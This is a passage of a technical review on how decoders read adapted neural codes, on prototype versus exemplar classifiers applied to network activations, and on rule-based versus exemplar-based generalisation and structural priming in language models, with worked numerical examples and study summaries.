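Let *r*ᵢ be the response of channel *i*, and let *c*ᵢ be its label, the value it prefers. Four rules are common:

- **Most active channel**, or winner-take-all: report the label of the channel with the highest response.
- **Label average**: report Σ*c*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σ*r*ᵢ. For features that run in a circle, such as the orientation of a line, the corresponding rule is the *population vector*. Each unit contributes an arrow in its preferred direction, as long as its response, and the readout is the direction of their sum.
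- **Opponent index**: report (*R* − *L*)/(*R* + *L*), where *R* is the total response of the channels that prefer values above the norm and *L* is the total for those that prefer values below it.
- **Maximum likelihood**: report the value that would make the observed responses most probable. If every channel has the same amount of Gaussian noise, this is the value whose usual pattern of responses is closest to the observed pattern.

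Exposure adds a choice between a fixed and a corrected version of each rule. A fixed decoder keeps the labels, weights or expected patterns that suited the units before exposure. A corrected decoder either undoes the change in the units' responses or is refitted to the adapted responses.

### Five channels and their aftereffects

Suppose five channels prefer the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on some facial feature, with the average face at 0. A channel that prefers *c* responds to a face at *x* with exp(−(*x* − *c*)²/2), a bell curve with σ = 1. Exposure to an adaptor multiplies each channel's responses by 1 − 0.5 × its response to the adaptor. This is the usual one-dimensional picture of an exemplar code. The table shows how an adaptor at 1 affects a test face at 0.

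| Channel | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the adaptor | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Fraction of response kept | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Response to the test before exposure | 0.14 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Response to the test after exposure | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Before exposure, every rule decodes the test as 0. Afterwards, the middle channel is still the most active, so winner-take-all still gives 0. The label average is −0.34 divided by 1.79, or −0.19. Maximum likelihood gives −0.27 if it uses the pre-exposure patterns and assumes equal noise. A decoder that divides each response by the fraction that remains after exposure recovers the original responses and gives 0.

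Adapting to the average face should have no effect in a norm code. For a test face at 1, this adaptor moves the label average from 0.87 to 1.03 and the opponent index from 0.833 to 0.847. The two readouts are on different scales, but they can be compared by finding the face that would have given each new reading before exposure. That face is at 1.21 for the label average and 1.04 for the opponent index, so the shifts are about 0.2 and 0.04. The next table gives shifts converted this way for four test faces.

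| Adaptor | Readout | Test at −1 | Test at 0 | Test at 1 | Test at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Label average | −0.21 | 0 | +0.21 | +0.28 |
| 0 | Opponent index | −0.04 | 0 | +0.04 | +0.07 |
| 1 | Label average | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.08 | +0.11 |
| 1 | Opponent index | −0.25 | −0.24 | −0.20 | −0.15 |

With the label average, these channels behave as an exemplar code should. The average face is as strong an adaptor as the face at 1, and adapting to the face at 1 shifts test faces at 0 and 2 in opposite directions. The adaptor also shifts a little, because the row of channels stops at 2 and isn't symmetrical around 1. With the opponent index, the same channels look very much like a norm code. Adapting to the face at 1 shifts every test face in the same direction, including the adaptor, and adapting to the average face does very little.

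The middle channel accounts for almost all of the label average's shift after adaptation to the average face. It has a label of 0, so its activity pulls the label average towards 0, and exposure halves that pull. If this channel had kept its full response while the others adapted, the label average for the test at 1 would still be 0.87. The opponent index omits the middle channel and compares only the two sides, which adaptation to the average face weakens by similar proportions.

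Under both readouts, the more extreme adaptor shifts the average face less, which is a sign of the bell-shaped tuning. Moving the adaptor from 1 to 2 reduces the shift from −0.24 to −0.17 on the opponent index and from −0.21 to −0.16 on the label average. In this example, the test Zhao and colleagues used, with increasingly extreme adaptors, depends less on the choice between these two readouts than the test with the average face does.

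Winner-take-all shows no aftereffect here only because the test faces lie exactly at the channels' preferred values. With five channels, its reading can only change in whole steps. After adaptation to 1, the boundary between readings of 0 and 1 moves from 0.5 to 0.83, and the boundary between 1 and 2 moves from 1.5 to 1.17. The reading for a test at 0.6 therefore drops from 1 to 0, and the reading for a test at 1.4 rises from 1 to 2, so the aftereffect is repulsive on both sides of the adaptor. If the channels were closely spaced, winner-take-all would read the test at 0 as about −0.34, a larger aftereffect than the label average gives.

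Two decoding rules can also agree on the aftereffect when there are many channels. In *The effect of neural adaptation of population coding accuracy*, Cortes, Marinazzo and colleagues (2011) simulated 128 orientation-tuned units in primary visual cortex. The units adapted to a line for 300 milliseconds, either because each unit's own activity reduced its firing or because the excitatory connections between units weakened. A population vector and winner-take-all, both using the units' original labels, gave virtually identical aftereffects, with test lines appearing to tilt away from the adaptor. The tuning curves of individual units shifted towards the adaptor, but the units nearest to it lost so much of their response that the population's reading still moved away. Extrapolating from the tuning of a few recorded units would therefore have predicted the wrong direction.

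### Fixed and corrected decoders

The aftereffect can depend more on whether the decoder accounts for adaptation than on which rule it uses. In *Is the Homunculus "Aware" of Sensory Adaptation?*, Seriès, Stocker and Simoncelli (2009) call a decoder "unaware" if it stays fixed during adaptation and "aware" if it corrects for it. They simulated 100 units tuned to directions of motion. Exposure to an adaptor reduced the units' responses by up to 85 per cent, most in units that preferred the adaptor's direction. An unaware maximum-likelihood decoder then shifted its estimates of nearby directions away from the adaptor, matching the aftereffect in people, while an aware one produced no aftereffect.

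The researchers repeated the comparison with three other rules. The fixed version of each produced repulsion similar to that seen in people. Among the corrected versions, a decoder that averages over all possible directions, weighted by their probability, was unbiased, and the best linear decoder was off by about one degree. Winner-take-all was biased towards the adaptor, even though the researchers had corrected each response for the lost gain. Noise probably explains this, because dividing a weakened response by the fraction of gain remaining also magnifies its random variation, so units near the adaptor would win more often than they should.

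The two decoders differed in the same way in a second simulation, where the units had no preferred value and responded more strongly to images with higher contrast. Exposure to high contrast made the units less sensitive. The fixed maximum-likelihood decoder then underestimated contrast, as people do, while the corrected decoder did not.

A repulsive aftereffect doesn't establish that the brain uses a fixed decoder. Seriès and colleagues point out that even a corrected decoder can be biased if it has few units, noisy responses or a restricted form. In their simulations, though, these biases were small and usually attractive rather than repulsive. With six units, for example, the corrected maximum-likelihood decoder shifted readings towards the adaptor by up to about 1.5 degrees.

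A fixed decoder does not always produce repulsion. When Seriès and colleagues kept the decoder fixed but moved the units' preferred directions away from the adaptor, the decoded direction moved towards the adaptor. When every unit's response to a given test stimulus fell by the same fraction, there was no bias, because the units' responses stayed the same relative to one another.

Zhao and colleagues took their model of tilt and facial gender from this work, including the maximum-likelihood decoder. After adaptation to a line tilted by 15 degrees, their model decodes a line tilted by 3.3 degrees as vertical. A fully corrected decoder on the same channels would have predicted almost no aftereffect for any adaptor. Bell-shaped tuning and a decoder that does not fully correct for adaptation therefore together predict the rise and fall in the aftereffect that they later found in people.

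A decoder can also overcorrect. In *Attractive serial dependence overcomes repulsive neuronal adaptation*, Sheehan and Serences (2022) showed people a series of tilted gratings and asked them to judge each one from memory. Six people did this in a scanner, and their reports were biased towards the previous grating by up to 3.5 degrees. But the orientations that the researchers decoded from these people's visual cortex were biased away from the previous grating in every region examined, by up to 14.5 degrees.

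To reconcile these results, they modelled a population in which each grating weakened the units that responded to it. A fixed decoder of this population produced repulsion, like the scanner data. A decoder that corrected for the weakening produced no bias, and one that overestimated it produced attraction. Two models fitted the reports equally well. One overcorrected, and the other corrected accurately but also assumed that the new grating would resemble the previous one. A fixed decoder with the same assumption fitted significantly worse. The reports therefore suggest some correction for adaptation but do not establish which decoding rule was used. The task also required holding a grating in memory, which might itself have biased the reports.

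In studies of trained networks, the researcher often decides whether the decoder is fixed. Vinken and colleagues used fixed decoders. Refitting their gender classifier to the adapted activations, with the true morph levels as labels, would probably have moved the boundary back near the middle, provided the activations still separated the faces. A refitted decoder tests whether the activations still contain the information, while a fixed one tests how an unchanged later stage would decode them.

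Although the weights of the network's later layers are frozen, those layers may not be fixed decoders in Seriès and colleagues' sense, because the adapted activity may carry information about the adaptor that they could use. In the five-channel example, the responses depend on only two unknowns, the test and the adaptor, so without noise a suitable decoder could in principle recover both. But a network trained only on unadapted activity hasn't been trained to do this.

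### Exchanging the code for the decoder

The examples so far apply several readouts to one code. It is also possible to change the code and the readout together so that no output changes. As before, *f* and *f*ₐ are the code before and after exposure, and *g* is the readout. Choose any invertible map *A*, meaning a transformation of the activity that loses no information. Now replace the code with *A*∘*f*, which applies *A* to the original activity, and replace the readout with *g*∘*A*⁻¹, which undoes *A* before applying the old rule. For every test face and every adaptor,

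*g*(*A*⁻¹(*A*(*f*ₐ(*x*)))) = *g*(*f*ₐ(*x*)).

The new code and readout therefore give the same reported values and aftereffects as the old ones. More participants, more test faces or a wider range of adaptors would not distinguish the two pairs.

The two opposed units in the previous section respond to a face at *x* with *R* = 10 + *x* and *L* = 10 − *x*, and the readout is 10(*R* − *L*)/(*R* + *L*). Suppose *A* replaces the two responses with their sum *S* and their difference *Δ* = *R* − *L*. Before exposure, *S* is always 20 and *Δ* is 2*x*, so one new unit has constant activity and the other signals how far the face is from the average, and on which side. The matching readout is 10*Δ*/*S*. If exposure leaves *R* with 70 per cent of its response and *L* with 90 per cent, the average face evokes 7 and 9 in the original code and 16 and −2 in the new one, and both readouts give −1.25.

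One could rewrite the five exemplar channels in the same way, as five sums and differences that include *R* − *L*. A unit that computed *R* − *L* would output zero at the average face, a positive value on one side and a negative value on the other. An experimenter with only the reported values could not tell whether the population contained such a unit or five bell-shaped channels.

This argument applies only if *A* stays the same before and after exposure. If the new description needs a different map for each adaptor, its decoder also needs the adaptor's identity as an input. That makes it a corrected decoder, so comparing it with the original fixed decoder would confound the change of description with the correction for adaptation. The map must also be invertible over all the activity that occurs, including adapted activity, because no map can separate two faces that a code represents with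 the same activity.

### Restricting the decoder

If *g* can be any function, a suitable readout can compensate for any invertible change of code *A*. Restricting the readout can prevent this. For example, if only weighted sums are allowed, the compensating readout *g*∘*A*⁻¹ must be a weighted sum, which is usually impossible when *A* is non-linear.

Ross and Palmeri applied such a restriction by giving all three of their simulated face codes the same kind of output layer. Their comparison complements Emery and Webster's, which varied the readout as well as the code.

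Restricting the readout to weighted sums needs some justification other than the aftereffects themselves. One justification is that the next layer of a feedforward network starts by computing weighted sums of its inputs. However, if an invertible linear map *A* mixes the units of one layer, multiplying the next layer's weights by the inverse of *A* gives exactly the same weighted sums as before. The restriction therefore cannot distinguish *R* and *L* from their sum and difference.

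Measuring how well people or networks discriminate small differences is a partial check on the readout. According to Seriès and colleagues, the smallest difference that an observer can reliably detect is proportional to

σ/(1 + *b*′),

where σ is now the spread of the readings when the same stimulus is repeated, and *b*′ is the rate at which the bias changes along the feature. A readout that only stretches its scale increases σ and 1 + *b*′ by the same factor, so it changes the reported values without changing the threshold. Seriès and colleagues also derived a lower limit on the threshold that holds for every decoder, biased or not. It depends on the code's *Fisher information*, a measure of how much the distribution of responses changes when the feature changes slightly.

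*Are high-level aftereffects perceptual?* treats selective changes in sensitivity near the adaptor as reasonable evidence that exposure altered the encoding, because a biased decision does not easily explain them. But these changes also depend on the readout. In simulations by Cortes and colleagues, adaptation that weakened the connections between units slightly reduced Fisher information for every test orientation, yet winner-take-all became better at discriminating lines near the adaptor. Winner-take-all had been using the available information inefficiently, so it could improve while the code got worse. Better discrimination is safer evidence of a better code if the decoder was already using nearly all the available information before exposure. Even then, it would not distinguish *f* from *A*∘*f*, because a fixed invertible map leaves the Fisher information unchanged.

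### Recording the units

An experimenter who records the units can determine *A* for the population under study by checking whether it contains bell-shaped channels, opposed pools or a unit that signals a difference. The recordings do not show which readout the rest of the system uses.

In *Decoding contextual influences on auditory perception from primary auditory cortex*, Englitz, Akram and colleagues (2024) applied two readouts to the same recordings and obtained opposite predictions. They used artificial tones whose pitch runs in a circle, so that raising a tone by an octave returns it to the same sound. The step between two tones half an octave apart can sound as if it goes up or down. People hear it as rising if it follows a sequence of tones from the range just above the first tone, and as falling if the sequence comes from the range just below.

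The researchers recorded from 662 cells in the auditory cortex of seven ferrets as they listened to these sounds. The first readout decoded the pitch of both ambiguous tones. The decoded pitches had shifted away from the preceding tones, which lengthened the path between them on the side where those tones had been. If listeners hear the step along the shorter path around the circle, as they do with unambiguous pairs, they should hear the opposite of what people report. The second readout used the cells' preferences for rising or falling pitch, giving more weight to cells tuned near the tone being played. It predicted the direction that people hear, because the preceding tones had produced a matching imbalance between cells that prefer rising pitch and cells that prefer falling pitch.

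The recordings alone did not favour either readout, so the choice between them depended on the human reports. Using those reports assumes that ferrets and people hear the sounds in the same way, because the ferrets listened passively and gave no reports of their own. A similar mistake with a trained network would be to decode a feature accurately from a layer and assume that later layers use the same directions of activity as the decoder. Testing that assumption requires intervening on the activity.

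### Knowing where adaptation acts

Knowledge of the adaptation mechanism can rule out maps that the reported values allow. In the example with opposed units, exposure simply multiplied *R* by 0.7 and *L* by 0.9. In terms of the sum and difference, the same change is

*S* → 0.8*S* − 0.1*Δ* and *Δ* → 0.8*Δ* − 0.1*S*.

In the sum-and-difference description, each unit must lose activity in proportion to the other's activity. This description predicts the same reports, but it is wrong if independent evidence shows that exposure scales each original unit separately. More generally, if the units lose different fractions of their responses, the only linear maps that preserve separate scaling are those that reorder the units or rescale them individually.

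The predictions also depend on where adaptation acts. In the five-channel example, each channel adapted before the opponent index combined them, and adapting to the average face shifted a test at 1 by 0.04. If the two pooled signals *R* and *L* adapted instead, adapting to the average face would leave the index unchanged, because that face drives both pools equally. This would be true even with the same bell-shaped channels and the same readout. Emery and Webster's model allows adaptation at either the encoding stage or the decoding stage.

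In biological vision, comparing successive areas can help show where adaptation occurs. *Cascaded Effects of Spatial Adaptation in the Early Visual System* reports that exposure changed only the strength of responses in the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. In the primary visual cortex, exposure also changed which stimuli cells preferred. A model in which cortical cells sum their inputs with fixed weights explained both results, so the cortical cells may have inherited the change, as later layers did in the adapted AlexNet.

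## Prototype and exemplar classifiers applied to the same activations

The decoding rules in the previous section mostly turn activity into a number, such as an age or an orientation. When the output is a category, such as "dog" or "truck", the readout is a classifier. Researchers also use the terms "prototype" and "exemplar" for classifiers, but an exemplar classifier doesn't need exemplar units, because it can compare whole patterns of activity from units of any kind. The success of either classifier is therefore not, on its own, evidence about the code.

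### Averages and stored members

Let *y* be the pattern of activity that an input evokes, *p* the average pattern for a category (its prototype) and *e* the pattern for one stored member. A prototype classifier scores the category by

*S* = exp(−|*y* − *p*|²/2σ²),

and an exemplar classifier by a sum over all the stored members,

*S* = Σ exp(−|*y* − *e*|²/2σ²).

The classifier assigns each item to the category with the highest score. To predict how often people will choose each category, modellers usually raise the scores to a power and divide each result by the sum of the results.

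Suppose a ticket machine reads only the age of a face and has to choose between two fares. Its stored examples of the discount fare are aged 8, 12, 68 and 72, with an average of 40. Its examples of the full fare are aged 25, 30, 35 and 50, with an average of 35. With σ = 10, the two classifiers give these answers:

| Age | Nearer average | Prototype answer | Summed similarity, discount | Summed similarity, full | Exemplar answer |
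|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | Full | 1.96 | 0.50 | Discount |
| 40 | 40 | Discount | 0.05 | 2.42 | Full |
| 70 | 40 | Discount | 1.96 | 0.14 | Discount |

The prototype classifier gives a discount to everyone older than 37.5, so it overcharges the child and undercharges the 40-year-old. The average age of the stored discount passengers is exactly 40, but none of them is within 28 years of that age.

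Psychologists have also tested people on items that prototype and exemplar classifiers categorize differently. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) describes an experiment by Smith and Minda in which items had six binary features. One category was built around 000000 and the other around 111111, but each also contained an exception, such as 111101 in the first category. A prototype classifier puts the exception in the wrong category, while an exemplar classifier with narrow enough tuning classifies it correctly. People misclassified the exceptions early in training and classified them correctly later.

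### Why the final layer can be read as a prototype rule

As with exemplar units earlier, −|*y* − *p*|² expands to −|*y*|² + 2*p*·*y* − |*p*|². The first term is the same for every category, so it doesn't affect which category is chosen. The other two terms form a weighted sum of the activity, with weights 2*p* and bias −|*p*|². The prototype classifier is therefore linear, and the boundary between two categories is flat. The boundary is also flat if the distance weights some dimensions more than others, as long as every category uses the same distance weights (in statistical terms, has the same covariance). If each category has its own distance weights, squared terms remain and the boundary can curve.

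The final layer of an ordinary classification network also computes a weighted sum and a bias for each category. Its decision is nearly always exactly equivalent to choosing the nearest of a set of points, one per category. Adding the same vector to every category's weights, and the same constant to every bias, changes no decision. These adjustments can make each bias equal −|*p*|², where *p* is the category's point, as long as there are more units than categories and no category's weights are redundant. VGG-16 easily has enough units, with 4,096 feeding 1,000 object categories. The resulting points need not be averages of anything, though.

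This does not show what the earlier layers do. Suppose the ticket machine had a layer with two rectified units, one measuring how far an age is above 37.5 and the other how far it is below, and a third unit that added them. The discount examples would then average 30 on the third unit and the full-fare examples 8.75. A prototype classifier applied to that unit would give discounts to everyone under about 18 or over about 57, which is correct for all eight examples. It would work because the earlier layer had merged the two clusters of discount ages into one.

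Classifying by the actual average of each category's activations often works well too. Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, classified the activations of frozen vision, language and audio networks by projecting them onto each category's average, scaled to length 1. They report that this method closely tracks a trained linear readout. On the 1,000 ImageNet categories, the method was 85.5 per cent accurate with the activations of DINOv3, a vision network with about seven billion weights.

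They also found that errors arise because members of a category differ from its average partly in the direction of rival categories' averages. When the researchers randomly rotated each category's deviations around its own average, keeping their size and their relations to each other, accuracy rose to 100 per cent. The "prototype code" of their title therefore describes how whole clouds of activity lie relative to one another, and does not require any unit to store or subtract an average.

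### Comparing the classifiers with human judgements

*Capturing human categorization of natural images* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) tests whether prototype or exemplar classifiers better predict how people sort photographs. The researchers collected 511,400 judgements from 2,570 people on 10,000 small images from ten categories, such as cats, frogs, ships and trucks. They represented each image in five ways: its raw pixels, a hand-designed summary of local edge directions (HOG), the internal code of a network trained without labels (BiGAN), and the final-layer activations of two networks trained to classify such images, AlexNet and the more accurate DenseNet.

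They fitted three prototype models and two exemplar models on each set of features. The simplest prototype model used plain distance. The other two learned from human judgements how much to weight each dimension, one using the same weights for all categories and the other using separate weights for each category. One of the exemplar models also learned weights shared across categories, and they reported whichever exemplar model did better.

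The choice of features affected how well the models predicted people's choices much more than the choice of classifier did. Every model predicted well from AlexNet's and especially DenseNet's activations, and poorly from the other three feature sets. Within each feature set, the prototype models with learned weights did about as well as the exemplar model. The best prototype model correctly predicted people's second most common answer for 2 per cent more images than the exemplar model did, and for 3 per cent more than the network's own output probabilities did. *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale* (2019), an earlier version of the work, claimed in its abstract that prototypes outperform exemplars, but the published abstract claims only that they can perform comparably.

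People were nearly unanimous on most of the images, some 8,800, so the models had little room to differ there. The models' advantage over the network's own output came from the more ambiguous images. Battleday and colleagues warn that AlexNet and DenseNet were trained to make categories separable by flat boundaries, which favours prototype models. They answer that prototype and exemplar models also tied on pixels and HOG features, which nobody designed for that purpose. But that tie is weak evidence, because none of the models fitted people's judgements well on those features.

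Their simulations suggest another reason for the tie. When each category was a mixture of two clusters, exemplar models beat prototype models in spaces with few dimensions, and their lead grew with more training examples. In spaces with many dimensions, the two did equally well once they had enough examples. Battleday and colleagues explain that a flat boundary can separate categories in many ways when there are many dimensions, so a model limited to flat boundaries loses little.

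Broad tuning could also make the two classifiers converge. If all patterns are measured from the overall average, each stored member contributes a term that depends on the input through exp(*y*·*e*/σ²). In the earlier example with 50 dimensions and σ = 5, the exponent is typically about 0.3 in magnitude, so the exponential is close to 1 + *y*·*e*/σ². If the stored members have similar lengths, these terms add up to roughly a constant plus a multiple of *y*·*p*. An exemplar classifier with broad tuning is therefore almost linear, with the category average as its weights.

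A classifier can also fall between prototype and exemplar models by storing several averages per category. *From convolutional neural networks to models of higher-level cognition (and back again)*, by Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, reviews one such method, infinite mixture prototypes, which adds averages as the data require. It was no better than single averages at recognising individual handwritten characters, which tend to form one cluster each, but it was around 25 per cent better when the categories were whole alphabets.

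*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that prototype classifiers were slightly more accurate than exemplar classifiers (90.9 per cent against 87.5) when assigning objects to their categories using features derived from a large language model.

### ALCOVE on network features

The features can also decide whether an exemplar model works at all. ALCOVE, which Kruschke published in 1992, is an exemplar model that learns how much attention to give each input dimension. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2021), in *Modeling artificial category learning from pixels*, attached it to three convolutional networks trained on photographs. Each stored image *e* responds to a new image by

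exp(−*c* Σ αᵢ|*e*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|),

where αᵢ is the learned attention to unit *i* of the network and *c* sets how quickly similarity falls off. A linear layer turns these responses into a category. The convolutional networks themselves stayed frozen.

The test used a classic result by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins. People learn to divide eight pictures, which vary in three binary features such as size, shape and colour, into two groups of four. Divisions that depend on one feature are easiest, followed by those that depend on whether two features match, and then by three kinds of intermediate difficulty. The hardest division depends on all three features and has to be memorised picture by picture.

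When ALCOVE received the three features as three numbers, it reproduced this order in 57 per cent of simulations. With the networks' activations as input, it did so in 19 of 486 simulations (3.9 per cent), all of which used the same network and the same set of pictures. Versions that could not learn attention never reproduced it with either kind of input.

ALCOVE probably fails because its attention weights αᵢ can only scale each unit separately. That works when a single input encodes colour, but if colour is spread over hundreds of units that also respond to shape, no setting of the weights isolates it. As in the invertible-map argument, mixing the units keeps all the information but changes what a classifier restricted to weighting single units can do with it. The failure does not show that people don't use exemplars, or that the networks lack the three features.

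### Withholding a combination of features

In all of these studies, the researchers added the classifier on top of the network. To learn how a network generalises by itself, one can instead withhold some of its training data. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) adapts a test of this kind from psychology. Green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", whatever their shape. The learner sees a green diamond, a purple diamond and a purple circle, and then has to name a green circle, which it has never seen.

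A learner that has found the simplest rule, colour, answers "dax". A learner that relies on similarity has no clear answer, because the green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep. This is the *partial-exposure* condition. In the *zero-shot* condition, used for comparison, the learner sees only the two diamonds. Both kinds of learner should then say "dax", because no circle has been labelled a fep. Dasgupta and colleagues measure reliance on exemplars as accuracy in the zero-shot condition minus accuracy under partial exposure. A third condition, with only green diamonds and purple circles, shows which feature the learner uses when colour and shape both predict the label.

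The measure was first checked on models whose behaviour was known. Linear classifiers scored zero, Gaussian processes (which predict from similarity to the training data) scored high, and small neural networks fell in between. A recurrent network was then trained to tell positive from negative film reviews, with the presence of the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. It correctly classified about 84 per cent of the withheld reviews in the zero-shot condition, but only 30.1 per cent under partial exposure.

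A network that favoured neither feature would be right 50 per cent of the time, so something else was lowering the actual network's accuracy. The third condition, where the network was right only 19.7 per cent of the time, suggests that it found "film" easier to learn than sentiment. Dasgupta and colleagues found that image networks trained on photographs of celebrities relied on exemplars even after the analysis allowed for such preferences. When the researchers removed all the blond women from one network's training data, its accuracy at identifying blond men as male rose from 60 to 75 per cent.

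Networks like these normally end in a linear layer, which can be rewritten as a prototype rule. They still generalised like exemplar learners, so the form of the last layer does not determine how the whole network generalises.

The test can separate exemplar learners from rule learners, but not rule learners from learners that use averages. If colour and shape are each coded as 0 or 1, the average fep is purple and halfway between diamond and circle. The green circle is then at a squared distance of 1.25 from the average fep and 1 from the dax, so a prototype classifier labels it "dax", as the rule does.

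The exemplar formula does not always predict indifference either. If each mismatched feature multiplies similarity by *m*, and the learner sees the green diamond twice so that both names occur equally often, the summed similarities are 2*m* for "dax" and *m* + *m*² for "fep". If the learner chooses in proportion to these sums, the probability of "dax" is 2/(3 + *m*), which ranges from a half for very broad tuning to two thirds for very narrow tuning.

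### Information in the context and in the weights

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*, applied the partial-exposure test to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer can learn the names in training, which stores them in its weights, or get them from its context while the weights stay frozen. Chan and colleagues tested small transformers both ways, using artificial stimuli built from two vectors of 32 numbers, one for each feature.

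When the examples had been in the training data, the transformers always followed the rule. When the examples were only in the context, they chose the two names equally often. They rarely chose a third name that also appeared in the context, so they weren't simply guessing. The transformers had previously been trained to learn names from context, on tasks where rules and similarity worked equally well.

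The first result seems to conflict with Dasgupta and colleagues' finding that ordinary networks generalise from their training data like exemplar learners. A difference in stimuli may explain the conflict, since Chan and colleagues' transformers received each feature as its own block of numbers, whereas the other networks had to extract sentiment or hair colour from text or photographs.

A language model with 70 billion weights behaved differently from the small transformers. When its context paired colour and shape words with nonsense names, it followed the predictive feature more often than in a control condition where neither feature was more predictive. A model with 1 billion weights showed almost no such tendency, and one with 7 billion was in between. Training the small transformers on sequences that required a rule produced this tendency, but making them larger did not. Chan and colleagues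 suggest that natural language contains enough rule-like structure to produce the same tendency in large models. They did not test what the language models had learned in their weights, which would have required control over the training data.

Later comparisons complicate the contrast between learning from context and learning in weights. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave large models the same information either in context or through fine-tuning, and found that the models can generalise more flexibly from context. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on artificial languages with known grammars. Fine-tuning gave better results on new strings from the same distribution, but neither method was better outside it. Learning from context also depended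 more on which tokens made up the language, even with the same grammar. The choice of tokens would not affect a learner that had extracted only the grammar.

Partial exposure leaves a similarity-based learner undecided, but other tests can make it answer wrongly. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), the rule is whether the number of active cells in a neighbourhood is odd or even. Changing any one cell reverses the answer, so the patterns most similar to a withheld pattern all have the opposite answer. The paper proves that several kinds of similarity-based predictor must fail. A two-layer transformer nevertheless reached up to 100 per cent accuracy on the withheld case, and the researchers recovered an exact computation of the rule from its weights. This shows that a transformer can do more than compare inputs with stored cases, but it does not show how often large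 language models do so.

### Memorisers that appear to abstract

*Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) shows that the opposite mistake is also possible, using Jian and Manning's study of the language model GPT-2 as its example. Jian and Manning tracked how the model's predictions after different verbs changed during training. Verbs like "give" and "sell" became distinguishable as a class from verbs like "go" and "walk" about 50 training steps before verbs within a class diverged from one another, so they concluded that the model learns abstract classes first. A simple word-counting learner showed the reverse order, which seemed to confirm that GPT-2's order was a property of the model.

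Houghton and Kapatsinski applied the same criteria to simulated learners that estimate each verb's behaviour only from that verb's own occurrences, and so have no classes to learn. One learner, whose estimates moved smoothly towards the true values without sampling noise, still appeared to learn classes first in 85 per cent of 5,400 runs. Another seemed to learn individual verbs first when it smoothed its counts lightly, and classes first when it smoothed them heavily.

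The analysis counts classes as detected if verbs are closer to their own class than to the other one, however small the distances. It counts individual verbs as detected only if the distances exceed a fixed threshold. A learner whose predictions all start out nearly the same and separate slowly can therefore meet the relative criterion long before the absolute one. Houghton and Kapatsinski add that when a network uses the same weights for knowledge of classes and of individual verbs, what a verb shares with its class may not be separable from what is specific to it.

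## Priming language models with sentences that share a structure

Researchers also use exposure to test whether a language model has abstract classes of sentences, as well as of verbs. English has two common structures for describing a transfer. "The boy threw the ball to the dog" has a prepositional object, and "The boy threw the dog the ball" has a double object. People who have just encountered one of these structures tend to reuse it, and they find it easier to process in a new sentence. Because this happens even when the new sentence has different nouns and verbs, psycholinguists infer that the two sentences share a representation of structure. Priming tests on language models rely on the same reasoning.

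### Further training on one structure

Prasad and colleagues' extra-training experiment used 75 LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what they carry forward from word to word. The models had 100 to 1,600 units per layer and had learned from 2, 10 or 20 million words of Wikipedia. The seven structures looked like this:

| Structure | Example |
|---|---|
| Object relative | The cake that the boy ate won a prize. |
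| Reduced object relative | The cake the boy ate won a prize. |
| Passive relative | The cake that was eaten by the boy won a prize. |
| Reduced passive relative | The cake eaten by the boy won a prize. |
| Subject relative | The boy that ate the cake won a prize. |
| Coordination, subject first | The boy ate the cake and won a prize. |
| Coordination, object first | The cake ate the boy and won a prize. |

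The coordination sentences contain nearly the same words as the relative clauses but have no *gap*, the place in a relative clause where a noun is understood but not spoken (after "ate" in the top example). Random adjectives and adverbs varied the position of the words, so a model could not just learn that the third word is always "that".

For each pair of structures, Prasad and colleagues measured

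A(Y|X) = surprisal of Y before exposure to X − surprisal of Y after it,

averaging surprisal over all the words in the test sentences. A positive value means that exposure to X made Y more predictable.

Training moves a network's weights in the direction that most quickly lowers the surprisal of the training sentences. If *u*(X) and *u*(Y) are these directions for the two structures, then one small step of size η on X lowers the surprisal of Y by about η*u*(X)·*u*(Y). A(Y|X) is therefore large when training on either structure changes the same weights in similar ways. This similarity is indirect evidence that the two structures evoke similar activity in the network.

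A(Y|X) also tended to be larger for structures that were surprising to begin with. To correct for this, the researchers fitted the line

A(Y|X) = β₀ + β₁S(Y) + ε,

where S(Y) is the initial surprisal of Y relative to the average, and then subtracted β₁S(Y). The slope β₁ was 0.061. Suppose that exposure to X lowers the surprisal of Y by 0.50 and that of Z by 0.40, but Y started one unit above average and Z one unit below. The corrected effects are 0.44 and 0.46, so Z now counts as more similar to X.

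After correction, each structure primed itself more than it primed the others. Among object and passive relatives, priming was next strongest between structures that matched only in whether they were passive, then between those that matched only in whether they were reduced, and weakest between those that matched in neither. Compared with a match in passivity alone, surprisal fell by 0.17 more when the structure was the same, 0.06 less when only reduction matched, and 0.14 less when neither matched. Relative clauses of any type primed each other more than they primed coordination, though only by about 0.08. The two kinds of coordination also primed each other, even though many of the object-first sentences were nonsense.

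The evidence is weakest for the top level of the hierarchy, relative clauses as a whole. Prasad and colleagues ran the same test on networks with no training except the 20 exposure sentences, and compared these with trained networks on the ratio of priming within a class to priming outside it. Trained networks had higher ratios for classes whose members share function words, such as "that" or "by". For relative clauses as a whole, which share a gap but no particular word, trained and untrained networks did not differ. The researchers suspect that both were responding to the absence of "and". The ratios also fell as the amount of training text increased.

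Networks in which object relatives were more similar to other relative clauses were no more accurate at subject-verb agreement. In "The farmer that the parents love swims", for example, "that the parents love" is an object relative, and the verb "swims" must agree with "farmer". A network that groups object relatives with more common relative clauses could in principle learn agreement from all of them, so either the similarity was too weak to help or the networks did not use it for this task.

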